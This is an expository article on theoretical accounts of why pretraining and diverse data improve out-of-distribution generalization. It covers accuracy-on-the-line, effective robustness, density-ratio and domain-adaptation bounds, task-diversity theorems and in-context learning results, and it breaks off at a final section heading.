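# Why pretraining and diverse data improve out-of-distribution generalization: the theoretical accounts

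## Distribution shift, pretraining and how robustness is measured

Out-of-distribution generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to predict correctly on data that differ systematically from its training data. Deployed models constantly need this ability. A tumour classifier trained on one hospital's tissue slides may be used at another hospital, where the staining looks different, and a wildlife classifier may be given pictures from a camera in a new place. Accuracy usually drops when the data change in these ways. Pretraining, which means training a model on a large and varied dataset before training it on the task at hand, often makes the drop smaller but sometimes has no effect. Researchers have proposed several theories of why it helps when it does. Comparing them requires a few terms and a measure that separates robustness from accuracy.

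### Terms and a running example

A classifier that tells cats from dogs, for example, is trained on labeled photographs drawn from a training distribution, the process that determines which pictures appear and how often. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over those examples, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. New photographs from the same process are in-distribution (ID) test data, while pictures from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD). The change from one process to the other is a distribution shift.

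Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, describe a version of this task in which 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Now suppose that the test photographs reverse those proportions. Nothing in them is new, since the training set had its share of dogs on sofas, just not many. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce with non-negligible probability, so this is an in-support shift: only the frequencies have moved. If the test pictures are pencil sketches instead, the shift is out-of-support, because the training process would hardly ever produce such a picture. (Real shifts tend to mix the two. Some sketches look quite photorealistic.)

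Most of a neural network's layers turn an image's pixels into a vector of numbers, called the representation or features, and a final linear layer, the head, turns that vector into a prediction. "Feature" can also mean a property of the image that the vector encodes, such as the shape of an ear or the presence of a sofa. A core feature determines the label everywhere, while a spurious feature only correlates with it in the training data, as sofas do with cats. ERM has no built-in preference for core features, because detecting sofas also lowers the average training loss. A model that relies on sofas to recognize cats will do badly when that correlation reverses. On sketches, a model may instead fail because it relies on fur texture, which is missing from a pencil drawing.

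A model trained from scratch starts from random parameters, while a pretrained one starts from parameters shaped by earlier training, for instance on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Developers then adapt the pretrained model to the cats and dogs. Linear probing trains only a new head and leaves the features frozen, while full fine-tuning continues training every layer, and the choice between them affects OOD accuracy. "In-distribution" still refers to the task's own training data, here the photographs of cats and dogs, even though the pretraining set may contain sketches.

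### Accuracy on the line

Researchers in domain generalization spent years designing algorithms to beat ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), on unfamiliar data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested a range of these algorithms on seven datasets under uniform conditions and found that a careful implementation of ERM matched the state of the art on all of them. This made ERM the natural baseline but left open how its OOD accuracy behaves.

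Classical theory bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy only loosely, by a distance between the two distributions. When the distributions are far apart, the bound allows two models with equal ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracy. In practice, such models mostly had similar OOD accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that, for models with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test set closely predicted accuracy on several shifted test sets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this finding to more than 3,000 trained models and gave the pattern its name.

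The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a plot of raw accuracies bends near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy with its probit, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. An accuracy of 50% has probit 0, 84% has probit 1, and 97.7% has probit 2. Taori and colleagues used the closely related logit. On the probit scale, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variance among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer dataset that other researchers collected to imitate the original. For FMoW, a shift in which the test satellite photographs come from later years than the training set, the figure was 98.4%.

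Surprisingly few changes moved a model off the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing the regularization, stopping training early or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved a model along the line but not above it. Taori and colleagues found the same when they cut ImageNet down to fewer images per class or fewer classes. More data of the same kind improves OOD accuracy only by the amount the line predicts from the gain in in-distribution accuracy.

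Miller and colleagues offered a toy model in which such a line follows in two steps. Labels y are +1 or −1 with equal odds, and inputs in d dimensions scatter around the point y·μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). So m is the probit of the ID accuracy. Let the shift multiply μ by a factor a, add to it a step of length b in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread σ by c. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

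probit(OOD accuracy) = (a/c) × probit(ID accuracy) + (b/cσ) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the last term is small, of order 1/√d, for any classifier whose weights do not depend on Δ. All such classifiers fall on one line of slope a/c, regardless of their accuracy.

Pretraining can affect that last term. If the pretraining data carry information about the direction of the shift, θ may depend on Δ, the term can be large and positive, and the pretrained model ends up above the line. Real images are not two Gaussian clouds, but one prediction of the toy model held up in a test. It implies that the line should hold when the shift keeps the shape of the data's covariance and may break when the shift changes it. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the fit was poor (R² of 0.44). Using noise with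 the same covariance as the images raised R² to 0.93.

### Effective robustness

Because better models do better on shifted data anyway, raw OOD accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues give a pair of hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift; model B scores 90% and 76%. B wins on shifted data by a point, but it has lost 14 points on the way where A lost 5. Their remedy is effective robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

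effective robustness = OOD accuracy − baseline(ID accuracy)

The baseline is fitted to models that are not claimed to be especially robust. We can calculate an example by placing the two hypothetical models on a line through the origin of the probit plot with slope 0.7, the value Miller and colleagues used to simulate their toy model.

| | ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
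|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 75% | +2.8 points |
| Model B | 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 76% | −5.5 points |

Applying Φ to the fourth column converts it back to an accuracy. Φ(0.59), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.59, is 72.2%. Model A is above the line and model B is well below it, even though B answers more of the shifted test correctly.

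A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on ID data faster than on OOD data, so Taori and colleagues paired the measure with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. For example, networks trained to withstand tiny worst-case pixel changes had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average in a test on neighbouring video frames, but among models of one standard architecture, ResNet-50, that training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

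### Where the line breaks

The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy does not always hold. Miller and colleagues already reported an exception on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose OOD part comes from an unseen hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% OOD accuracy, which is chance level, to about 95%. Later work has found cases where models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy.

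In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues re-examined Camelyon17 by retraining the last layer of ten pretrained networks, which differed only in random seed, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). For nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, this pattern disappeared, and OOD accuracy varied widely among models with similar ID accuracy. They argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and proved a lower bound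 on OOD error for a linear classifier under those conditions.

In the indoor-cat example, among models that differ mainly in how much they rely on the sofa, those that rely on it more do better on ordinary photographs and worse on the reversed ones. Benchmarks rarely show this pattern. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most popular benchmarks don't test reliance on spurious features, not that these features are mostly harmless in practice. They argue that a shift that really tests this reliance should not produce a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

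Averaging can also hide such a test within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets on which models with better ID accuracy have worse OOD accuracy. For chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across models was 0.86 on the full OOD set of 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Searching for negative correlations tends to produce some, but they chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, and the correlation on random subsets stayed strongly positive. The size of the problem varies considerably between datasets. On PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly negative subset had 250 of 3,929 images when sketches were held out for testing. ID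 accuracy therefore still predicts OOD accuracy fairly well for the shift to sketches, but a single effective-robustness figure for X-rays averages over patients for whom the trend is reversed.

The measure is still usable, but it requires models trained from scratch to fall close to a line, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues study only shifts where they do. It also describes only the average over a test set.

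### The puzzle

Miller and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy on all three shifts. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite photographs, the fine-tuned models sat further up the same line as the models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, where the task is to name the animal in camera-trap photographs and the OOD pictures come from traps at new locations, the fine-tuned models formed a separate, higher line. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the two separate lines in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). The from-scratch line on iWildCam fits the data loosely (R² of 0.54), so the exact size of the gain is less certain than that there is one.

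The same unevenness appears among models trained on more than the standard ImageNet set. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, extra training data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the gains in effective robustness reached 29.1 points. On test sets of ordinary photographs, they were around one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Results remained uneven in later work at larger scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found large gains for some pretrained models on sketches, but at most 1.80 points for any of them on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected ImageNet test set.

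So the amount of pretraining data does not by itself predict the benefit, and the same pretrained model can be unusually robust to one shift but not to another. The proposed explanations fall into five kinds, which are roughly as follows for a shift from photographs to sketches.

- Coverage: the pretraining data already include sketches, or tasks and combinations of concepts close enough to them, so the test is not as new to the model as the fine-tuning data suggest.
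- Richer features: varied data lead the network to represent more of the properties that predict the label, outlines as well as fur, and some of these survive the shift.
- Connected domains: pretraining links photographs of cats to sketches of cats through pictures that resemble both, so a head that learned on photographs also works on sketches.
- Behaviour where the data are silent: photographs settle what the model does on photographs, and on everything else its behaviour depends on where the parameters started.
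- Damage by fine-tuning: pretraining supplies features that work for sketches, and full fine-tuning on photographs can distort them, so part or all of the gain disappears.

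## Coverage of the test inputs

The simplest of these accounts is that diverse training data cover the test inputs. In its strongest form, it holds that large datasets improve robustness only by turning out-of-support shifts into in-support ones, for which there is a guarantee that applies to any model.

### The density-ratio bound

Let p(x) be the density of the training inputs and q(x) that of the test inputs. Suppose that an input has the same label under both distributions, an assumption called covariate shift, and that q(x) is at most B times p(x) for every x. Write ℓ(x) for the model's loss at x, which is never negative. Then

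test loss = ∫ q(x) ℓ(x) dx ≤ B × ∫ p(x) ℓ(x) dx = B × training loss

Training loss here means the expected loss on fresh draws from the training distribution, so memorizing the training examples does not make it small.

In the example of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, with equal numbers of each animal, outdoor cats and indoor dogs each make up 5% of the training distribution and 45% of the reversed test distribution, so B is 9. A model that calls every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog is wrong on 10% of the training distribution and 90% of the test distribution. Its error grows by a factor of exactly 9, so no smaller factor could hold for all models.

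If the pool contains 20 equally weighted domains (photographs, sketches, paintings and so on) and the test uses just one of them, B is 20, or less if the domains overlap, because each domain supplies a twentieth of the pool. An average error of 1% then guarantees only that the error on the chosen domain is at most 20%, since all the mistakes could fall in that domain. To guarantee an error of at most 5% on every domain, the average would have to fall to 0.25%. With 100 domains the factor would be 100, so adding domains extends the guarantee to more tests but weakens it for each one.

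A subgroup that makes up 1% of the training distribution also has B = 100, so an average error of 1% guarantees nothing about accuracy on that subgroup. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of this worst case. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each available classifier predicts label 1 below some threshold and label 0 above it. For one parameter choice, the true label is 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 everywhere else. The best threshold is 0.97, which gives a training error of 1%, all of it above 0.99. If the test inputs come only from above 0.99, this classifier is always wrong. Re-weighting the training examples by q(x)/p(x) makes those above 0.99 count a hundred times as much and produces a threshold that classifies them correctly.

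### Support and span

If the test distribution produces an input that the training distribution cannot, no finite B exists. One new value is enough. In an example from *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023), training examples take n values with equal probability, and test examples take the same n values and one more. With n = 99, the ratio is 0.99 on the familiar values and infinite on the new one, although the new value makes up just 1% of the test. The remedy is to choose a cap t, use the bound where the ratio is below t, and assume that the model is wrong everywhere else:

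test error ≤ t × training error + share of test inputs whose ratio exceeds t

In the example, test error is then at most 0.99 times the training error plus one percentage point, so a small uncovered share of test inputs adds little error. But if the training set has only photographs and the test set has only sketches, the last term is 100% and the bound does not constrain test error.

A model can still predict well when the guarantee is empty. Suppose that y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ without noise, and that a linear model is trained only on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those two examples determine both weights, so the model predicts correctly at (50, −30), far from anything in its training set. If every training input were a multiple of (1, 0), the data would not determine β₂, however many examples there were. The test inputs can be absent from the training set, but the training inputs have to span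 them, meaning that each test input is a weighted sum of training inputs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version with noise. Their model is well-specified, which means that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and labels. Ordinary maximum likelihood on n training examples then has an excess test loss of order

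Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions. They measure how much information an average example provides about each direction in parameter space. The inverse of I_S is large in directions that the training data determine poorly, and the trace sums these uncertainties, weighted by how much the test loss depends on them. For linear regression with standard normal training inputs in d dimensions, and test inputs with mean α and variance σ² in every direction, the trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d. With d = 10 and σ = 1, the loss is of order 10/n without a shift and 110/n when the mean moves by 10, so the model needs eleven times as many examples for the same guarantee. The density ratio in this case has no upper limit, so the density-ratio bound would give no guarantee.

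Ge and colleagues also show that no algorithm using the same training data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. But the result depends heavily on the model being well-specified. If it is not, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer however much data it has. The remedy they analyse, weighting examples by the density ratio, again requires a finite B. They argue that large networks are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. That seems right, but their proof also assumes that only one parameter setting fits the training data best, and a very expressive network usually has many settings that fit the photographs equally well but give different predictions on sketches. The span argument is more convincing for a linear head on good features than for a whole network.

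Even when the pretraining inputs span the right directions, covering the test inputs can take many examples. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model trained first on examples from one distribution and then on a few from the test distribution, all labelled for the same task. The error in this analysis depends on how the two covariance matrices line up, not on a density ratio. For a large class of problems, on the order of N² pretraining examples do as well as N examples from the test distribution, so replacing a thousand test-distribution examples could take about a million pretraining examples. For some problems, combining the two kinds of data requires far fewer examples in total than using either alone.

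### The domain-adaptation bound and its limits

The density-ratio bound holds for every conceivable model, so it has to allow for every difference between the two distributions. A developer chooses from a limited class H of classifiers, and many of those differences may not affect any classifier in it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used this to derive the best-known bound in the field. For every classifier h in H,

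test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. The last term, λ, is the sum of training and test error for h*, the classifier in H that minimizes this sum.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most ½ d. The rate at which they disagree on training inputs is at most the sum of their error rates on those inputs.

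One can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier, from the class of such disagreements, to tell training inputs from test inputs. d is close to 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and 2 if it separates them perfectly, in which case the bound exceeds 100%. A deep network easily separates photographs from sketches, so for that shift the bound is as uninformative as the previous one. The bound may become useful if H contains only linear heads on fixed pretrained features, because a photographed cat and a sketched cat can have similar features even though their pixels differ.

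When the training data include some test-like inputs, the additive bound can be much looser than the density-ratio bound. If a share w of the training distribution is the test distribution itself, B is at most 1/w, but ½ d is only guaranteed to be at most 1 − w. For example, if the test distribution is one of 20 equally weighted training domains and the training error is 1%, the density-ratio bound is 20%, while the additive bound can be as high as 96% before adding λ. Wu and colleagues call additive bounds of this kind "very pessimistic" because they describe only the worst case.

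Still, a learner without test labels needs both conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The training distribution uses the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test distribution uses the even-numbered points, all with label 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. Threshold classifiers can barely separate the two sets, so d is tiny. Yet the classifier that is best on the training points is wrong on nearly every test point. λ is large because no threshold does well on both sets.

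The general proof uses two opposite labellings of the test points, both consistent with every training label. The learner receives the same data in either case, so it produces the same classifier. That classifier's test errors under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift with a small d is therefore not enough for any algorithm to guarantee a low test error, and a similar construction shows the same for covariate shift with a small λ. Making the supports overlap slightly does not help, because each test point can be given a tiny weight in the training distribution, which makes B finite but enormous and leaves the results of the examples unchanged.

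Re-weighting does not solve the problem either. If the test labels above 0.99 in the threshold example were 0 instead of 1, plain training would be right on every test input, and re-weighting would make the classifier wrong on all of them. This version breaks covariate shift because it changes the labels of shared inputs. Interleaving the training and test points, as on the line, restores covariate shift, but the learner still cannot tell which case it is in. If a model trained on photographs does well on sketches, its success must therefore depend on some further assumption or information, and pretraining data are an obvious candidate.

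### Coverage from unlabelled data

The density-ratio bound applies to the loss on the task itself, and most pretraining images have no cat or dog labels. So it is not obvious that sketches in a pretraining set count as coverage.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, study a setting in which an input x is connected to its label y only through a hidden representation z. They first fit a model of how x and z are related to m unlabelled examples, and then learn to predict y from n labelled ones. The excess error is of order

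√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n)

where C_Φ measures the complexity of the representation and C_Ψ that of the predictor on top of it. Learning everything from labels gives √(C/n) instead, with C the complexity of the two combined. In one of their examples, r hidden factors drive d measured variables, and a sharper analysis gives an error of order d/m + r/n, against d/n without pretraining. With 1,000 variables, 10 factors, 1,000 labelled examples and a million unlabelled ones, that is 0.011 against 1, ignoring constants.

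The gain requires an "informative condition", meaning that a good model of the unlabelled data must also recover z, up to changes that the predictor can undo, such as renaming clusters. This condition fails completely if x is standard Gaussian noise and z = Ax for an unknown matrix A. The inputs then have the same distribution whatever A is, so no amount of unlabelled data reveals anything about A. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses principal component analysis as a stand-in for pretraining and arrives at a similar pair of conditions. The structure in the unlabelled data must be strong enough to be detectable above the noise, and it must be relevant to the later task.

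Ge and colleagues prove that unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed when the labelled, unlabelled and test inputs all come from one distribution. The result could plausibly extend to shifts if a model learned the map from x to z from unlabelled photographs and sketches, and the map from z to y from labelled photographs. The labelled data would then have to cover only the values of z, which could be the same for a photographed cat and a sketched one.

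Later results support parts of this extension. *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows the pretraining inputs to differ from the task inputs. Its bound requires that progress on the pretraining task carries over to the final task. The bound also includes a penalty of four times the maximum loss times the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and once it exceeds a quarter, the penalty alone is larger than the maximum loss. The bound also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the labelled task data, so it does not cover training on labelled photographs and testing on sketches.

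Ben-David and Urner study a shift between labelled and test data in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They find that, even under strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and no more labels are needed than in ordinary learning. This is probably the clearest proof that covering the test inputs with unlabelled data can help under a shift. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) uses unlabelled test inputs to choose among models, because tuning on the training distribution neglects regions where test inputs are common but training inputs are scarce.

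The impossibility results still hold. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which a learner must decide whether to keep the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. The training and test distributions differ only in their labels, so the learner cannot make this choice from unlabelled test inputs. Similarly, a model can learn from unlabelled sketches which drawings resemble one another, but it needs a further assumption to match the groups of similar drawings to the right labels.

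### Does coverage assume its conclusion?

One could object that the account explains very little, because if "diverse data help" means only that the data already contained the test cases, it replaces generalization with ordinary learning. Recent theory does start from coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when a pretrained language model gives good answers enough probability for one of N attempts to succeed. They measure how often an answer drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as probable under that distribution as under the model, and prove that this must be rare for repeated sampling to work. They assume that the data themselves contain good answers. If a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, a failure rate of ε over all the answers is at most 10ε over the correct ones, which is the density-ratio bound with B = 10.

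But the assumption about the data is only part of their explanation, because a model could fail to inherit the coverage of its data. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to pass that coverage on to the model. In a graph-reasoning experiment, their measure predicted success over many attempts better than the usual measure of average fit did.

The usual defence of coverage, that one can check it from the data before testing any model, is only partly true. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples do not give accurate estimates of the standard distances between arbitrary distributions, and Chen and colleagues note that their own measure depends on an unknown density. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) makes the same point about B, and cites earlier evidence that corrections based on estimated ratios are fragile even under seemingly minor shifts. Coverage is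 also hard to check for images because almost no test picture recurs pixel for pixel. Whether old sketches cover a new one therefore depends on which pictures count as similar, which in turn depends on the features the model has learned.

Coverage can be measured more roughly, for example by the share of sketches in a pretraining set or the accuracy of a classifier that tells the two domains apart. These measurements make the account testable. It predicts that adding photographs to the pretraining set will not improve robustness to sketches. In the density-ratio bound, adding photographs even raises B, because the share of sketches falls. The account also predicts that removing the sketches will remove the gain. If a model still handles sketches well after that, coverage of inputs cannot be the whole explanation, and the data would have to cover something more abstract, such as the tasks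 that the features serve.

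## Coverage of tasks

Pretraining on many sketches may not prepare a model to recognize the animals in them, for instance if the labels record only whether the artist used pencil or ink. The second version of the coverage account therefore concerns the pretraining tasks, where a task is a rule that assigns labels to inputs. The same photographs can be labeled for many tasks, such as naming the animal or telling indoors from outdoors, and training on each task encourages the network to represent some properties of the image and not others. The model should do well on a new task if the pretraining tasks together required every property that the new task needs.

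### Shared features and task diversity

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They suppose that one set of features h serves every task, and that task j adds only its own head f_j, so its labels are f_j(h(x)) plus noise. Pretraining fits the features and t heads together, using n labelled examples of each task. The developer then fits a new head to m examples of a new task while the features stay frozen, as in linear probing. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the new task exceeds the best possible error by at most

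(1/ν) × √((C_H + t·C_F) / (n·t)) + √(C_F / m)

C_H measures the complexity of the features, and C_F measures the complexity of a single head. The last term is the error from fitting the new head. The square root in the first term is the error from learning the features and all t heads from n·t pretraining examples. Learning the new task from scratch would give an error of about √((C_H + C_F)/m), which is much larger when the features are complex and m is small.

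The remaining quantity, ν, measures task diversity. The pretraining data contain labels that depend on the true features, but not the features themselves, so pretraining may learn wrong features that barely raise the error on the pretraining tasks. The definition of ν compares candidate features with the true ones, after refitting the best head for each task to the candidate. The tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate, the increase in error on the worst new task is at most the average increase on the pretraining tasks divided by ν, plus a small ε. With ν = 0.01, a flaw that adds 0.001 to the average pretraining error could add 0.1 to the error on a new task.

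For linear heads, ν is at least a constant times the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the heads. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features with variance 1, perhaps fur texture and outline, and two pretraining tasks. The first has the head (1, 0), so its label depends on texture alone. The second has the head (1, 0.1), which adds a tenth of the outline feature. The average outer product is

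½ × ([1, 0; 0, 0] + [1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.01]) = [1, 0.05; 0.05, 0.005]

with semicolons separating the rows. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0025. For the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5] and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, about 200 times larger.

This eigenvalue is the increase in mean squared error, averaged over the pretraining tasks, when the network keeps only one feature, the best single mixture of the two. With the first pair of heads, the increase is just 0.0025. The labels have a variance of about 1, so noise can easily hide such a small increase. But on a new task that depends only on the discarded direction, the error is 1, or 400 times as much. With the second pair, the increase in pretraining error is 0.5, which noise is unlikely to hide.

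Adding a million more tasks with the heads (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in equal numbers would leave the eigenvalue at 0.0025. Adding a single task with the head (0, 1) to the original two would raise it to 0.33. More examples can compensate for similar tasks, but in this bound the error falls with the square root of their number, so offsetting a 200-fold smaller ν takes 40,000 times as many. (The bound is only an upper limit, so the real cost may be lower.)

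### Using all the pretraining data

Earlier theory treated the pretraining tasks as random draws from a pool of tasks. As Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, explain, the guarantee then improves with the number of tasks but not with the number of examples per task. They assume instead that the heads cover all directions about equally, and prove that every pretraining example then counts. In the linear case, with d input dimensions and k features, the excess error is of order

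noise variance × (k·d / (c·n·t) + k/m)

again without logarithms. Take 500 input dimensions, 5 features, 50 tasks with 5,000 examples each, 100 examples of the new task, and c = 1. The two terms in the brackets are 0.01 and 0.05. Without pretraining, the corresponding figure is d/m = 5, and 100 examples cannot even determine 500 weights.

The constant c allows the inputs to differ between tasks. The pretraining inputs must have, in every direction, at least c times the variance of the new task's inputs, so this theorem also assumes a form of input coverage.

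Both theorems assume that the new task comes with labelled examples from the test distribution. That assumption fails when a model is trained on labelled photographs and tested on sketches, but task coverage could still help. If pretraining has found k features that determine the label in the same way for photographs and sketches, the span argument applies to those k features instead of the d input dimensions. The pretraining inputs must still be broad enough for the features to be correct on sketches, so task coverage supplements input coverage. If task coverage does help, giving the same pretraining images fewer and coarser labels should reduce robustness, which input coverage alone would not predict.

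The guarantees weaken as the number of features grows. If every head has length 1, the eigenvalues of the average outer product add up to 1, so with 1,000 features the smallest is at most 0.001. Du and colleagues avoid part of this penalty by averaging over new tasks that favour no direction, but their bound for a fixed new task can be k times larger. The guarantees also depend on the heads being linear. When Tripuraneni and colleagues let each head be any increasing function of one shared feature, they could guarantee only that ν is at least 1/t, and only for new heads close to weighted averages of the old ones.

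### Tasks that arrive in the prompt

Large language models often handle a new task through in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model predicts the answer to another case while its parameters stay fixed. The examples in the prompt are then the m new examples, and the model must already have learned a procedure for using them. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies the diversity condition to this setting by comparing learning procedures instead of features. In its experiments, a fairly small number of pretraining tasks could be enough for transfer, and transfer worked better when the new task was close to the pretraining tasks.

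Much of the theory uses linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden weight vector w and contains examples that satisfy y = w·x, possibly with noise. The model has to infer w well enough to predict the next y. Each w is a task, so researchers can choose exactly which tasks pretraining covers.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on tasks defined by ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1, taken from a cap of the sphere. The cap contains every direction within some angle of a fixed central direction, so 90 degrees gives half the sphere and 180 degrees all of it. Models trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well only on tasks inside the cap. Models trained on wider caps had low error across the whole sphere, including on weight vectors almost opposite to the centre. Noise in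 the labels raised this threshold to about 135 degrees.

The share of tasks covered does not seem to determine this threshold. A 120-degree cap contains 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, but the switch happened near 120 degrees in both. The number of layers did not affect the threshold either.

The eigenvalue condition doesn't explain this either. A task vector w and its negative −w have the same outer product, so the average over half the sphere equals the average over the whole sphere. Diversity as Tripuraneni and colleagues define it is therefore already at its maximum at 90 degrees, when the pretraining tasks cover half the sphere, yet the transformers still did worse on the other half. A likely reason is that the theorem assumes a fixed rule for fitting the new head, which treats w and −w alike. A transformer also has to learn its fitting rule from the pretraining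 tasks, and that rule can work better on the side of the sphere where those tasks lie.

Such a bias helps inside the cap when prompts are short. There, the specialized models beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own cap, while the general models performed much like least squares. The optimal predictor for tasks from a cap would never infer a weight vector outside it, whatever the prompt contained. Goddard and colleagues point out that their transformers generalized beyond the cap because they had not learned this predictor.

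They also varied the number of distinct pretraining tasks from 4 to 2,048 across 480 models. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap, and a wide cap did not prevent this. Generalizing outside the cap required both enough tasks and a wide enough cap.

### Zero density inside the span

A model can also succeed on tasks that never appear in pretraining. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove this for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the layer that transformers use to combine information across a prompt. Each pretraining task has a weight vector w drawn from one of several subspaces. In the smallest case, w is always a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a vector such as (0.7, 0.7) has zero density in pretraining. Test error on that vector still falls to the noise level as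 both training and test prompts grow longer.

In this model, the layer averages y·x over the examples in the prompt, and for standard normal inputs this average approaches w. A learned matrix then keeps the directions that occurred in pretraining and removes the rest. Because this step is linear, a matrix that keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) also keeps every linear combination of them.

The model cannot recover the part of a test task that lies outside the span of the pretraining tasks. If the pretraining tasks span q dimensions and the test tasks come from a q-dimensional subspace tilted away from them by an angle θ, the test error approaches q·sin²θ plus the noise variance. With q = 10, the excess error is 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees, and longer prompts do not reduce it. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2 model, which uses ordinary nonlinear attention. The pattern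 also appeared when the tasks were curves. After pretraining on three families of curves, each made up of multiples of one cosine, GPT-2 had low error on combinations of the three.

These results attribute some apparent out-of-distribution successes to the span of the training tasks. But span cannot be sufficient for transformers in general, because even the 15-degree cap in the experiments by Goddard and colleagues spans all ten dimensions. The two sets of results may differ because the families that Kwon and colleagues use are symmetric, containing w and −w equally often, while a narrow cap lies on one side of the origin.

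### When more diversity hurts

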